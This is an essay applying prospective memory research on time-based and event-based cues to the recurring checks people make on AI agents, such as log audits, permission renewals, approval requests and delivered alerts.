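# Time-based and event-based reminders for human reviews of AI agents: what prospective memory research predicts about missed checks

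## What prospective memory is and which checks people owe AI agents

Prospective memory is remembering to carry out an intended action later, without anyone asking at that moment. People rely on it to take a pill at noon or to pass on a message the next time they see a colleague. *Remembrance of Things Future* (Dismukes, 2010), a review written at NASA's Ames Research Center, found only a few papers from before 1990. That year, Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel published a laboratory task that other researchers could copy and vary. The field now produces more than a hundred journal articles a year, according to *Prospective Memory*, a chapter by Bayen, Rummel and colleagues for *The Oxford Handbook of Human Memory*.

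People who use AI agents have new intentions of this kind to remember. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as access to a database or a mailbox. Someone has to review what the agent did and decide whether it should keep its access. These checks recur, and they tend to come due while the person responsible is busy with something else.

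Suppose an engineer at an insurance company looks after an agent that settles routine claims. Her duties are ordinary. Every Friday afternoon she has to read the agent's log for the week. Once a month she reviews a sample of settled claims to judge whether the agent still behaves as the company wants. Each quarter she has to decide whether to renew its access to the customer database. Alerts can come at any time, for example when the agent pauses for her to approve or reject a payment above its limit. She does all this alongside her main job, which is writing software for the claims department.

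That software work is the ongoing task, meaning the work a person is absorbed in when the time comes to act. Landsiedel, Williams and Abbot-Smith (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis and Critical Review of Prospective Memory in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, follow McDaniel and Einstein in including an ongoing task in the definition of prospective memory. The person must interrupt that task to act, and some time must pass between forming the intention and acting on it. Without that delay, the job is closer to keeping watch, because the person can hold the intention in mind throughout. If the engineer spent all Friday watching the agent's actions, she could still fail, but she would not be relying on prospective memory.

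A cue is the time or event that marks the moment to act. A time-based task is due at a set time or after a set interval, like the Friday log. Some time-based tasks have an exact due time, while others have a broad window. For example, she can make the quarterly decision on any day before the access runs out. An event-based task is due when a particular event happens. If she plans to check the agent's refund rules the next time a customer complains about a refund, the complaint is her cue. In most experiments, people forget time-based tasks more often than event-based ones.

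Some events work much better as cues than others. Dismukes describes an experiment in which people named the famous faces in a series of photographs. Some also had to press a key whenever they identified a man called John, and others whenever they saw a man with a pipe. The first group remembered better because naming the faces already made them think about names, but not about pipes. A cue is focal when the ongoing task already makes the person process it, and nonfocal when noticing it takes extra attention. Suppose the engineer means to inspect the agent's work whenever it pays the same claim twice. A duplicate payment is a focal cue while she is reconciling payments, but if she is fixing the layout of the payments screen, she may have one in front of her for an hour without reading it.

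Researchers disagree about how a cue brings an intention to mind. McDaniel and Einstein hold that a focal or very distinctive cue can do this by itself. Rebekah Smith has argued that people must always give some attention to preparing for the cue. Much of the evidence comes from response times: people often do the ongoing task more slowly while they carry an intention, but slow down less when the cue is focal. Results conflict on whether a single focal cue slows them at all, and Bayen and colleagues report that the two camps have moved closer. The dispute matters less to the engineer than it might, because both camps expect a nonfocal cue to need attention, and she has little to spare on a busy day.

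Some events are harder to notice than the pipe, which was at least in the picture. Loft, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Poorer event-based compared to time-based prospective memory* that people outside the laboratory often have to go and look for the event. A warning on a dashboard is a cue only for someone who opens the dashboard, and nothing on the engineer's own screen prompts her to open it. She needs a habit or a plan of looking every so often, which is itself close to a time-based task. A delivered alert, a notice that appears where she is already working, can have the same text as the dashboard warning but demands much less of her memory because she doesn't have to remember to look for it.

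Remembering *that* something is due is also separate from remembering *what* it is. Psychologists call these the prospective and retrospective components, and according to Dismukes, the prospective component fails more often. Loft and colleagues had 79 people do arithmetic on household bills while keeping a few chores in mind, such as taking clothes out of a washing machine. Participants did roughly seven in ten of the chores at the right moment, and later identified nearly nine in ten on a four-option multiple-choice test. Recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it unaided, so the test slightly overstates what they remembered, but they generally knew what they were supposed to do.

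A note explaining how to read the log therefore addresses the engineer's retrospective memory, the component that fails less. Retrospective memory can still fail in recurring checks, because people sometimes forget whether they have already done a periodic task, such as taking a daily pill. After forty Fridays of similar logs, she could mistake a memory of reading last week's log for a memory of reading this week's.

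### Four duties and their cues

The engineer has four kinds of duty in her week. A scheduled review is a person's check of an agent's behaviour, due at a fixed interval, like her monthly sample of claims. A permission renewal is a decision, due by a set date, on whether an agent keeps its access to a system or a kind of action. A log audit is a later check of the record of what an agent did. An approval request is a prompt for a person to allow or refuse an agent's next action. The intervals and defaults in the table are illustrative, since companies set their own.

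| Duty | Cue | Interval (illustrative) | Who or what produces the cue | If nobody acts (illustrative) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduled review | A date | Monthly or quarterly | The reviewer's own memory, unless someone has set a reminder | The agent carries on as before |
| Permission renewal | An expiry date | Quarterly or yearly | The access system, if it sends a notice; otherwise the reviewer | Access lapses and the agent stops, or access simply continues |
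| Log audit | A date, or an incident | Weekly, or after an incident | The reviewer for the weekly reading; whoever reports the incident for the other | The log stays unread and the agent carries on |
| Approval request | The prompt itself | None; possibly many a day | The agent | The agent waits, or gives up on the action |

The last column matters as much as the cue. If the engineer overlooks an approval request, the claim stalls and somebody complains, so she finds out. If she forgets to read the log, the agent keeps settling claims as usual, and she may never learn that she missed a check. Whether she notices a missed permission renewal depends on the default. Someone will call to complain if the agent's access has expired, but if access continues until she revokes it, the agent keeps permissions that nobody has reconsidered.

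Approval requests don't fit neatly under prospective memory, because the agent prompts the person. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, discuss a different problem, approval fatigue, in which people keep approving requests but stop paying close attention. Prospective memory matters when an engineer postpones a request. She may decide to answer it after a call, and then has to remember that intention like any other. If newer messages have pushed the prompt out of view, she also has no cue to remind her.

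### What a calendar alarm changes

Taking food out of the oven can be either a time-based or an event-based prospective memory task. Dismukes gives taking cookies out of the oven in 20 minutes as a time-based example, and Landsiedel and colleagues give taking a cake out when the timer goes off as an event-based one. In the second example, somebody has set a timer, so the cook has to respond to a sound instead of keeping track of the minutes.

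A calendar alarm also turns the Friday log from a time-based task into an event-based one. The log is still due at a set time, but the engineer now has to notice the alarm and act on it instead of keeping track of the time. Block and Zakay (2006), in *Prospective Remembering Involves Time Estimation and Memory Processes*, observe that the two types overlap, since seeing a clock can itself serve as an event. They still find it useful to distinguish what a person must start unprompted from what the surroundings prompt. Kvavilashvili and Fisher (2007), in *Is Time-Based Prospective Remembering Mediated by Self-Initiated Rehearsals?*, kept the action and the delay the same and changed only the cue. People had to telephone the experimenter a week later, either at an agreed time or when they received a certain text message.

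Tsai and Gilbert (2025), in *Strategic reminder setting for time-based intentions*, found signs that people handle the task differently when a reminder is available. Participants had to press a key after 10, 20 or 30 seconds while doing a demanding letter-matching task, and one group could see the clock only by pressing a button. Without reminders, this group checked the clock most often just before the key press was due. When they could ask for a reminder, their checking no longer increased near the deadline, probably because they were waiting for the clock to flash as the reminder. These delays were far shorter than a week, so the finding may not apply to weekly reviews.

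A two-day test gives a better idea of how much an alarm helps. In *Between Alarms and Scheduling*, Silva, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) asked 152 students at a Portuguese university to send an email 48 hours later at 7 p.m. They told one group to use no aids, had another set an alarm or similar reminder on the spot, and had a third schedule the email for automatic sending. The shares of students whose email was sent within 15 minutes of 7 p.m. were 37%, 84% and 92%, respectively. Chance could easily explain the gap between the alarm and scheduling groups, but not the gap between the no-aid and alarm groups. Some of the 63% in the no-aid group who missed the window sent the email late rather than forgetting it altogether.

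An alarm is therefore a large improvement, but about eight of the fifty students in that group were still off schedule. Silva and colleagues explain that an alarm takes over the timekeeping, while the person still has to remember the intention and carry it out. Scheduling the email automates the action as well. The engineer cannot schedule her judgement of a log, but her company could schedule the agent's database access to end, so that the safe outcome happens whether or not she remembers.

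Relying on the alarm may also have a drawback. In the same experiment, students without aids reported thinking about the email nearly six times over the two days, against three and a half times for those with a reminder. *Let it go* (Dupre and Ball, 2026) notes that such stray thoughts can strengthen an intention and make timely action more likely. If so, someone who trusts an alarm is less likely to remember the task on their own when the alarm fails to sound or sounds at a bad moment.

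Reminders at work often come at a bad moment. Suppose the alarm goes off at four on Friday while the engineer is on a call about a broken release. She dismisses it, meaning to read the log afterwards, and now has to rely on memory. Bayen and colleagues describe a model in which a person must detect the cue, retrieve the intention, and fit it in with whatever else is going on before acting. The alarm helped her with the first two steps, but the call got in the way of the third. So I would put less weight on whether a check is officially "timed" or "triggered" than on which event actually reaches the reviewer and whether she can act when it does.

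### Four ways to miss a check

Suppose the agent has been paying one repair garage twice since August, and an accountant notices in October. A check should have caught this but didn't. The failure could be any of four kinds, though it looks like only one kind to the engineer's manager.

She may have forgotten. She meant to read the log on Friday, spent the afternoon on the release, and thought of the log again on Sunday evening.

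She might instead have skipped the check on purpose. In that case, she remembered it at four o'clock, looked at the state of the release, and decided that the log could wait. A louder alarm would not have helped, because she hadn't forgotten.

She may also have read the log without noticing the double payments. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) documents this kind of failure among 36 people overseeing AI agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied a lot. A record of completed checks would not reveal this kind of failure.

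A check can also be missed because it is no one's job. For example, the launch plan might have called for a weekly log audit, but the colleague who did it changed teams in July and no one took it over.

Only the engineer who forgot had a failure of prospective memory. A model that Matthias Kliegel and colleagues proposed in 2002 helps show why. It divides prospective memory into forming an intention, retaining it, initiating the action and executing it. With the orphaned audit, no one currently responsible ever formed an intention. The engineer who missed the double payments carried out the check but did it badly. The one who skipped the log reached the point of acting and chose not to. Forgetting means that the intention existed and nobody had revoked it, but it did not come to mind when it was needed.

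The distinction between forgotten, deliberately skipped and unassigned checks matters because reminders help with forgetting and little else. The three are hard to tell apart afterwards because they all leave the same missing entry in the review record, and it is easier to tell a manager "I forgot" than "I decided not to". To find out which problem it has, an organisation would need to record who was responsible for each check and whether they received a reminder, and to ask soon after a missed check why it was missed.

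Psychologists disagree about what counts as prospective memory. Lia Kvavilashvili and Judi Ellis would reserve the term for a delayed task that a person has explicitly resolved to do on a particular occasion, which would apparently exclude most habits and interrupted jobs that someone fails to resume. Dismukes prefers to include all of these, because people in each situation think of themselves as having forgotten. The wider usage suits agent reviews better, because by the fortieth Friday the engineer reads the log out of habit rather than by explicit resolve, and she can still forget to do it.

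Nobody appears to have measured how often reviewers of AI agents forget a check that is due. A search for such work leads instead to studies of the agents' own memory. *PM-Bench* (2026) gives language-model agents an adapted version of Virtual Week, a psychological test in which people play through simulated days and must remember errands along the way. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) also tests whether the agent remembers, with instructions that take it through a day from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and say there will be no reminders. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* is more relevant because it studies human operators in charge of machines, but their work still differs from checking a log each week. Any prediction about the engineer's Friday checks is therefore an inference from people doing other things, many of them students waiting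 a few minutes at a screen.

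## Experiments in which timed tasks were forgotten more often

Most of those students did a version of the same experiment, which Einstein and McDaniel (1990) devised in *Normal Aging and Prospective Memory* to find out whether old people are especially likely to forget an intention. They asked young and old participants to perform an action whenever a target event occurred, and also gave them three tests of memory for things already learned. The older group did worse on the tests but remembered the action about as well as the younger group. That result started a long argument about ageing, so many of the experiments below compare people in their twenties with people in their seventies.

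The procedure has since become standard. Participants first learn an ongoing task on a computer. Usually, as Loft and colleagues describe it, they see a string of letters and press one key if it spells a word and another if it doesn't. They do one block of these with nothing else to remember, which gives a baseline for speed and accuracy. The experimenter then adds an intention, such as pressing a third key if the name of an animal appears, or when five minutes have passed. In careful versions, participants next do some other activity, so that they may stop thinking about the instruction. They then begin a second block of letter strings without being reminded of the intention.

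If the action is due at a certain time, participants need a clock. The experimenter puts it out of view or hides it behind a key press so that every look at it can be recorded. The two main results are how often people acted on time and how much the intention slowed their work on the letter strings. Some experimenters also ask participants afterwards what the instruction was, so that they can exclude anyone who forgot what to do rather than when to do it.

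Researchers count a timed response as on time if it falls within a set window, which ranges from a few seconds to a minute according to *Redefining the pattern of age-prospective memory-paradox* (Schnitzspahn, Kvavilashvili and Altgassen, 2018). Some responses scored as forgotten in these experiments would therefore be acceptable in an office, where the engineer could open the Friday log at two minutes past four without being considered late.

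### Time cues against event cues

Einstein and McDaniel's first participants responded only to events. Five years later, Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues (1995) also tested time-based tasks in *Aging and Prospective Memory*. In one experiment people had to act every ten minutes, and in another whenever a particular word appeared. A third experiment used a new procedure to compare the two kinds of cue directly. Older people did worse than younger people when the cue was a time but not when it was a word. The researchers had suspected this because they thought that ageing mainly affects remembering that people have to start for themselves, and nothing prompts a person when a timed task is due.

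A larger age gap isn't enough to show that times are harder than events for everyone, which takes a direct comparison of the two kinds of cue. Loft and colleagues list the 1995 study and *Effect of Age on Event-Based and Time-Based Prospective Memory* (Park and colleagues, 1997) among several in which people were less accurate with times than with events. The 1997 paper reports two experiments built around a working memory task. Some participants also had to respond to an event during the task, others had to act at set times, and control groups did only one of the jobs.

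Uttl (2008), in *Transparent Meta-Analysis of Prospective Memory and Aging*, points out that when nearly everyone gets an action right, the test has no room to show a difference. He found this ceiling in many published comparisons, including one from Park and colleagues. Uttl was writing about age, but a ceiling also hides differences between cues. If almost everyone responds to the event, the scores can't show how much easier it was to remember than the timed task.

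The best source for a comparison with clear numbers is a master's thesis from Illinois State University, *Comparing Time and Event Based Prospective Memory* (Conte, 2015). Conte analysed the results of 254 students in seven groups. Three groups had to say "flower word" if a flower's name appeared among the letter strings. The only flower name, "daisy", appeared after about one, three or six minutes, depending on the group. Another three groups had to say "time's up" after one, three or six minutes, and could look at a stopwatch behind the computer screen. The last group had nothing to remember. Each student in the other six groups had one chance to respond, and Conte accepted responses up to ten seconds before or after the due time.

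In Conte's thesis, 91% of the students waiting for a flower responded, compared with 68% of those waiting for a time. The reported test statistic is too large to be correct for a gap of that size, but with more than a hundred students in each group, the gap is still unlikely to be due to chance. Conte excluded students who couldn't remember their instruction afterwards, so the gap comes from failing to act at the right moment.

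The students with the flower cue paid for their success, however. They took 779 milliseconds on average over each letter string, against 697 for those with a timed action and 676 for those with nothing to remember. Jäger and Kliegel (2008), in *Time-based and event-based prospective memory across adulthood*, likewise found that an event-based intention interfered more with the ongoing task than a time-based one. Loft and colleagues cite that study as one where people were about equally accurate with both. So in the standard experiment, people usually do worse with times and at best do equally well, though some of the advantage of events may come from extra attention. (Loft and colleagues' own household experiment, where people had to go and look for the events, came out the other way.)

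The gap between 91% and 68% is weaker evidence for event-based reviews than it looks. "Daisy" appeared in the middle of the screen, in the task the students were already doing, and they were watching for it closely enough to slow down by a tenth of a second per item. The engineer can't watch that closely for a week, let alone a quarter. If the result applies to her, it should apply best to events that appear in what she is already reading.

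### Checking the clock

In 1982, Harris and Wilkins studied how people keep track of time, which may help explain why timed tasks are harder. As Kvavilashvili and Fisher recount, participants watched a two-hour film and had to carry out a simple action at set times, every three or nine minutes. The clock was behind them, so they had to turn round to see it. They looked a little at the start of each interval, seldom in the middle, and most often as the due time approached, so a graph of their looks is roughly J-shaped.

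In Harris and Wilkins's Test-Wait-Test-Exit model, a person forms an intention to act at a certain time, then waits until it seems worthwhile to check whether that time has come. Each check is a "test". If it is too early, the person waits and tests again later. If a test falls within the period when the action still counts, the person acts and exits the loop.

On this account, clock checks near the deadline matter more than the total number of checks. Suppose an action is due at six minutes, with a window of ten seconds either side, and people misjudge unwatched time by a fifth. Someone who checks six times in the first three minutes and then estimates the remaining three will act about 36 seconds early or late and miss the window. Someone who checks only once, at five minutes and 45 seconds, has just fifteen seconds to estimate, so they will be off by three seconds and act within the window.

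In *Temporal dynamics*, a review of time-based tasks, Fakour Manavi, Loprinzi and Smith (2026) conclude from earlier work that clock checks around the due time predict success, but the total number of checks does not. In one of the studies they draw on, children had to take cupcakes out of an oven or recharge batteries after 30 minutes of playing a video game. The children also checked the clock often in the first five minutes, which the researchers thought was to calibrate their sense of time. Conte's students also checked more often near the due time. Some experimenters do find that people who check more often in total are more likely to succeed, but this may be because frequent checkers are more likely to look at the right moment.

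The Test-Wait-Test-Exit model doesn't explain how a person decides when to check the clock again. Fakour Manavi and colleagues explain this with a model by Dan Zakay and Richard Block, in which an internal pacemaker gives off pulses and a counter adds them up. A gate between them opens wider the more attention a person gives to time. Someone absorbed in other work lets fewer pulses through, counts less time than has passed, and so should check late. An experiment by Huang, Loft and Humphreys is consistent with this model. Their participants had to respond once, after eleven minutes. When the experimenters discouraged them from looking at the clock, they did the letter task more slowly, presumably because they were keeping time in their heads.

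Nobody runs this loop in the same way over a week. Kvavilashvili and Fisher note that when an action is due every minute or two, the intention may never leave a participant's mind, which Uttl would call vigilance. The engineer does stop thinking about her plan to read the log, and has to remember it later. She still faces a coarser version of the same problem, because she needs to ask herself at some point on Friday afternoon what is due, and asking on Tuesday helps much less. If Test-Wait-Test-Exit applies over a whole week, one look at her list of duties after lunch on Friday helps as much as several looks earlier in the week.

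The quarterly decision has a broader window. If she can make it at any time in the last two weeks before the access runs out, checking her list at least every two weeks guarantees that she will look at it during the window. If she checks once a month, the chance is about half.

### Whether an event cue needs attention

Ideally, an event makes this checking unnecessary. Kvavilashvili and Fisher describe several accounts of how the intention comes back to mind. It might return automatically because the person has linked the event to the action, or the person might notice the event and then have to search their memory for why it matters. Rebekah Smith argues that neither is enough without some attention beforehand. McDaniel and Einstein's opposing "multiprocess view" is that whether people need that attention depends on the cue and on what else they are doing.

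Conte looked for slower responses to the last 25 letter strings before the due moment, when anyone watching for the cue should be slowest. The figures are average response times in milliseconds.

| Delay before the due moment | Waiting for a time | Waiting for a flower word | Nothing to remember |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 791 | 865 | 730 |
| 3 minutes | 743 | 742 | 680 |
| 6 minutes | 776 | 725 | 695 |

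After one minute, the students waiting for the name of a flower were 135 milliseconds slower than those with nothing to remember. After six minutes the gap was 30 milliseconds, which chance could easily explain. Accuracy drifted downwards, but the drop was not statistically reliable. McDaniel and Einstein can take this as a sign that students had stopped watching and that the word "daisy" alone reminded them of what they had intended to do.

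Smith can reasonably reply that an experiment with about 35 students in a group can miss a small slowdown, and that intermittent attention would be even harder to detect. Intermittent attention also fits the multiprocess view, since Conte notes that an intention that pops into mind may set off a short spell of watching. I don't think these response times can settle the matter. The students waiting for a time were still clearly slower at six minutes, but that doesn't help much either, because some of them were probably leaning over to look at the stopwatch.

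For a check due in a week or more, neither camp can rely on continuous watching, which Schnitzspahn and colleagues call unrealistic over hours or days, so the quality of the cue has to make up for it. Kvavilashvili and Fisher summarise the research as showing that people remember better when the event is distinctive and specific, and when they associate it strongly with the action. That would favour a message headed "Read the claims agent's log" over one headed "Weekly digest available", even if both reach the engineer at the same time.

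### Longer intervals

Most of these experiments last only minutes, so they can't show how much worse people do when the interval is a week or a month. Fakour Manavi and colleagues, including Rebekah Smith, examined the effect of interval length by pooling 93 comparisons from 22 earlier studies. They found that people did better on time-based tasks after a shorter interval than after a longer one.

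The average difference was 0.67 standard deviations (Hedges' g). At that size, the average person with a short interval would do better than about three quarters of the people with a long one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 1.09, so the true average could be modest or very large. For healthy people alone, the estimate was 0.75. There was no detectable difference between studies done in a laboratory and those done in daily life.

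Results vary widely around the average, and about 80% of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The true effects have an estimated standard deviation of about 0.93, which is larger than the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, longer intervals would do no harm, or would even help, in roughly a quarter of settings.

There were also signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results may have stayed unpublished. A standard correction for missing studies left the average unchanged. The paper also reports that it would take 19,908 studies with no effect to make the result statistically insignificant. This figure is of limited reassurance because the calculation assumes that the missing studies found no effect on average, and some may have found the opposite effect.

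Another difficulty is that studies define a "long" interval differently. Five minutes was the long interval in one study and the short interval in another. In the second study, children aged seven to eleven had to remind the experimenter to make a phone call. After five minutes, 11 out of 20 did so on time, but only one child did after ten. Conte found no reliable effect of interval length between one and six minutes. Park and colleagues found that people did better when the action was due every minute than every two minutes, but the one-minute group also had more practice, with twelve chances in twelve minutes rather than six. One study of people with head injuries and healthy controls even found better performance after 45 minutes than after ten.

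The studies in daily life are closer to the engineer's schedule. Dawn McBride and her colleagues asked people to post a card to the researchers on a set day, which was 1, 2, 5, 14 or 28 days away. Young adults did worse as the number of days grew, while older adults did worse only at 28 days. In a later experiment, students had to send a text message after one, three or six days, and they also did worse after longer delays. In a different study by Schnitzspahn's group, young adults did slightly better after three days than after one, but the task also differed, with a text message after one day and a phone call after three.

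I would guess from this that a monthly review is easier to forget than a weekly one, and a quarterly decision easier still. I am less sure about the quarterly decision, because the longest interval in these studies is 28 days and a quarter is about three times that. People also posted one card, whereas the engineer reads a log every Friday. Uttl treats habitual tasks, such as taking the same medicine every evening, as a separate kind of prospective memory. A weekly reading could plausibly become a habit, but a decision made four times a year probably won't.

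That doesn't mean a company should make every check weekly. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the engineer forgets 5% of her weekly log readings and 25% of her quarterly decisions. In a year she would miss two or three readings and one decision. A missed reading matters less if she reads two weeks' entries the next Friday, but a missed decision leaves the agent's access unexamined for six months.

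### The office badges and the telephone call

The laboratory tasks, such as saying "time's up", are also unlike what people intend to do at work. In *Prospective Memory in Everyday Tasks*, Holbrook and Dismukes had eight people write down their own intentions for a week. The participants framed these differently from the way experimenters do, and the researchers concluded that the difference affects whether people remember. Few experiments compare time-based with event-based tasks outside the laboratory, but two of them are unusually informative.

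Sellen, Louie and colleagues (1997), in *What brings intentions to mind?*, studied people at their workplace. According to Conte's account, the staff wore electronic badges with a button, and had two weeks to get used to them so that the badges themselves wouldn't act as reminders. For one week, they had to press the button whenever they entered the common area, and for another week, every two hours, starting between 7:30 and 9:00 in the morning. In both weeks they also pressed it whenever the task crossed their minds, so the researchers could see when people thought about the task as well as when they did it.

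People thought about the timed task more often than the one tied to the common area, but did it less reliably. They tended to think of it on staircases and in corridors rather than at their desks, where they were busier. Remembering at 11:20 does little to help with a task due at noon, unless it leads to another thought at noon. Being in the common area reminded people of the other task when it was due.

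Only one person did better with the timed task. In an interview afterwards, this person said they had tied the button press to something that happened at the same time every day. The engineer could likewise read the log straight after the Friday team meeting instead of at four o'clock. If the badge result applies to her, that should work better, although she would lose the cue in weeks when the team doesn't meet.

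Kvavilashvili and Fisher's telephone experiment, with its week-long delay, is the closest match to a weekly review. The third of their three studies compared time and event cues in 43 psychology students. The students with a time cue chose a convenient half-hour slot to ring on the evening of the seventh day. The others had to ring as soon as they received a text message from a particular sender, and knew only that it would come within ten days. It came on the seventh evening and read "Have a nice day!", which gave no hint of what to do. Everyone kept a diary of each time they thought about the call.

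Of the students whose diaries the researchers analysed, 10 of the 19 with an agreed time (53%) rang within ten minutes of it, compared with 16 of the 20 with a text message (80%) who rang within ten minutes of receiving it. With so few people, the gap could still be chance. All four late callers in the text message group had been unable to read the message straight away, while eight of the nine in the time group admitted that they had forgotten. Counting late callers with a good excuse as successes gives 58% against 100%, a gap that chance is unlikely to produce, but this relies on the excuses being true.

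The text message was effectively a delivered alert, since it arrived on a phone the students used every day. The experiment therefore supports sending the engineer a message more directly than it supports event-based reviews in general. Even an uninformative message worked, which is encouraging, though the students had only one such message to remember.

In their diaries, students with an agreed time recorded more than nine thoughts about the call on average, against fewer than seven for the others. On the last day, they recorded almost twice as many as the others. Within the time group, students who thought about the call more were also more likely to ring on time, but the group's extra thoughts didn't make up for having no outside cue.

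Only 6% of the thoughts in the time group and 3% in the other came from deliberate planning. In the first study, in which 39 students had to ring on a Sunday, about two thirds of the thoughts followed a chance prompt, such as seeing a telephone or hearing a lecturer talk about memory. About a quarter had no apparent cause, and only 9% came from planning. This is a problem for Test-Wait-Test-Exit if the "tests" are supposed to be deliberate. In Wilkins's rival Random Walk model, people's thoughts wander from one subject to another, and an intention comes back only when something happens to bring them near it. Kvavilashvili and Fisher still prefer Test-Wait-Test-Exit because so many thoughts had no visible prompt. They suggest that the intention stays faintly active and sometimes surfaces by itself.

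If reviewers are like these students, the engineer will rarely stop to think about which checks are due. She will usually remember to check the log because someone mentions the agent, or for no reason she can name. She probably gets many such prompts if she sits among the claims staff, but may get hardly any if she looks after the agent from another office.

Telling a reviewer that the check is important may not help much either. In the second study, with 74 younger and older adults, the researchers told half of them that a call more than ten minutes late would make their whole week of diary entries worthless. The warning made no reliable difference. But most people in the other half were already well motivated, so we can't infer much about a reviewer who doesn't care.

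Nearly all the failures were late calls. Of the 128 people across the three studies who had an agreed time to call, only three didn't call at all that day. Some were hours late, and one student called at midnight. A late check would usually be good enough for the Friday log, because the entries are still there on Monday. But a late quarterly decision would be no help if the agent's access had renewed automatically or expired the day before.

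## A 2026 experiment in which event cues were missed more often

In the badge and telephone studies, people came across the event without trying, but in Loft and colleagues' household task, people would miss the event unless they went to look for it. As the researchers predicted, this reversed the usual advantage of event cues.

Participants added up household bills in an on-screen office. Now and then, a picture of a phone showed a text message with a new chore. Some chores were due when something changed in another room, such as the washing machine's light turning purple or a man called Tom appearing in the living room. Others, such as stirring the soup, were due after a set number of minutes. Participants could check the time with one click on a clock icon, but to find out whether the washing machine had finished, they had to click the bathroom icon and look.

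Each person did two blocks of roughly twenty minutes, each with two event chores and two timed chores. The delays ran from three to ten minutes and averaged six and a half for both kinds of chore. A response counted if it came within 20 seconds after the event, or within 10 seconds either side of the due time, so both kinds had a 20-second window.

The same people also took the Memory for Intentions Screening Test, an established clinical test in which they solved word-search puzzles while remembering to do eight small jobs. In this test, the examiner sat opposite them and presented the events. One job was to sign their name when the examiner showed them a red pen. A timed job was to announce a break after fifteen minutes, with the clock behind their left shoulder. The scores below are the average share of jobs that people did on time.

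| Participants | Household task, event | Household task, time | Screening test, event | Screening test, time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1: 79 people aged 18 to 49 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Experiment 2: all 45 people | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Experiment 2: the 20 younger people | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Experiment 2: the 25 older people | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

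If the kind of cue made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the first household task would occur in about one in a thousand experiments. The gap is modest in practice. Each person had four event chores and four timed ones, so a gap of 0.12 means about one extra missed chore for every two people.

The second experiment repeated the first with a group aged 65 to 95 added, and the gap came out in the same direction. Among the older people alone it could be chance, partly because they did so few chores of either kind on time. (One sentence in the paper has this experiment's screening-test result backwards, but the table and the main analysis agree that people did better with events.)

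The timed scores on the two tests in the first experiment can't safely be compared, because the screening test allowed people one or two minutes either side of the due time. With the same window, they would probably have done better on the timed chores. So although the timed scores are almost identical, they don't show that only the events became harder. The comparison between cues within each test doesn't have this problem.

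### Remembering to look

Loft and colleagues attribute the reversal to the need to remember to look. Nothing on the bills prompts participants to open the bathroom, and remembering to open it is harder than remembering to stir the soup because there is no set time to look.

If the light could change at any point in ten minutes and a response counts only if it comes within 20 seconds, a person must look at least every 20 seconds, or about thirty times, to be sure of catching it. For soup due at eight minutes, one look at the clock shortly beforehand is enough.

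This explanation fits the scores, but the experiments don't test it directly. The chosen room appeared beside the office, so a participant could have left the bathroom open and glanced at it occasionally. Loft and colleagues report how often people checked the clock, but not how often they opened the rooms. Both experiments also used the same four events and four timed chores, so these particular events may have been hard to spot. The researchers suggest a better test, which would put event and timed chores in separate blocks and see which slowed people down more on the bills.

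Knowing when an event is likely should help if the difficulty is remembering to look. *Looking for cues over time* (Laera, Del Missier and colleagues, 2025) examined this with the usual letter-string task. In one version, participants pressed a key every two minutes and could call up a clock. In another, they pressed it when a certain syllable appeared in the letters, which also happened every two minutes. A third version added to the syllable task by also letting participants press the space bar to see the percentage chance that the syllable would appear within the next four strings. This figure rose steadily from 20% to 90% for half of the participants and jumped around for the rest. Everyone knew that the syllable would appear shortly after the figure reached 90%.

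People checked the clock mostly near the deadline, as in earlier experiments. They averaged less than one check in the first half-minute and more than three in the last. People spread their checks of the forecast evenly, even when it climbed as regularly as a clock. Those with the steady forecast checked it a little over twice in every half-minute. The total number of checks was similar for the clock and the forecast.

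Laera and colleagues suggest that people found a percentage less familiar than a clock and may not have trusted it. Nobody had told them that the figure would rise regularly, either. So people may not work out when to look unaided, but the finding doesn't mean that they can't learn. If most warnings about the claims agent follow the nightly payment run, the engineer's company would do well to tell her so and suggest that she look each morning.

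The forecast did help people respond, raising accuracy from 84% to 91% whether or not the figure was predictable, though they worked slightly more slowly on the letters. In a second experiment with 142 people online, accuracy rose from 77% to 86%, but among those who had the same kind of cue with and without the forecast, the gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance. People also checked the forecast more often when the cue was a syllable than when it was a whole word, about three times per half-minute compared with two. This would be expected if nonfocal cues took more effort to notice.

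These participants could still notice the syllable without opening the forecast, because it appeared in the letters they were already reading. Here they did better with events than with times, as in most experiments. The size of that advantage is unclear. Laera and colleagues report 60% for the timed task in their text but 96% to 99% in their table, possibly because they used different scoring windows.

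### Dashboards, queues and delivered alerts

A company that sets up an AI agent can put its warnings on a page that the reviewer must open, like the bathroom cue, or send them to the reviewer as alerts, like the red pen cue.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can run tasks on a schedule with nobody watching. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app*, the results then "land in a review queue". This queue is in the "Triage" section of the app's sidebar, and the app automatically archives runs with nothing to report, according to OpenAI's documentation, *Automations*. How much someone has to remember depends on how often they use the app. A programmer who has it open all day will see the sidebar anyway, but a manager who uses it once a month has to remember to open it. Archiving keeps the queue short, but anyone who wants to check an archived run has to remember to look for it.

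Other companies have added alerts that are sent to people. Salesforce's *Agentforce Studio’s New Health Monitoring Tool Aims to Catch ‘Silent Failures’* introduces a dashboard of agents' error rates, response times and handovers to people, but acknowledges that "You can't stare at a dashboard 24/7", so the product emails someone when a figure crosses a limit the customer has set. In October 2026, Relevance AI's *Error, approval, and escalation alarms added to Tasks page* announced alarms for when too many of an agent's tasks fail or are waiting for approval. These can go to email, Slack or Teams.

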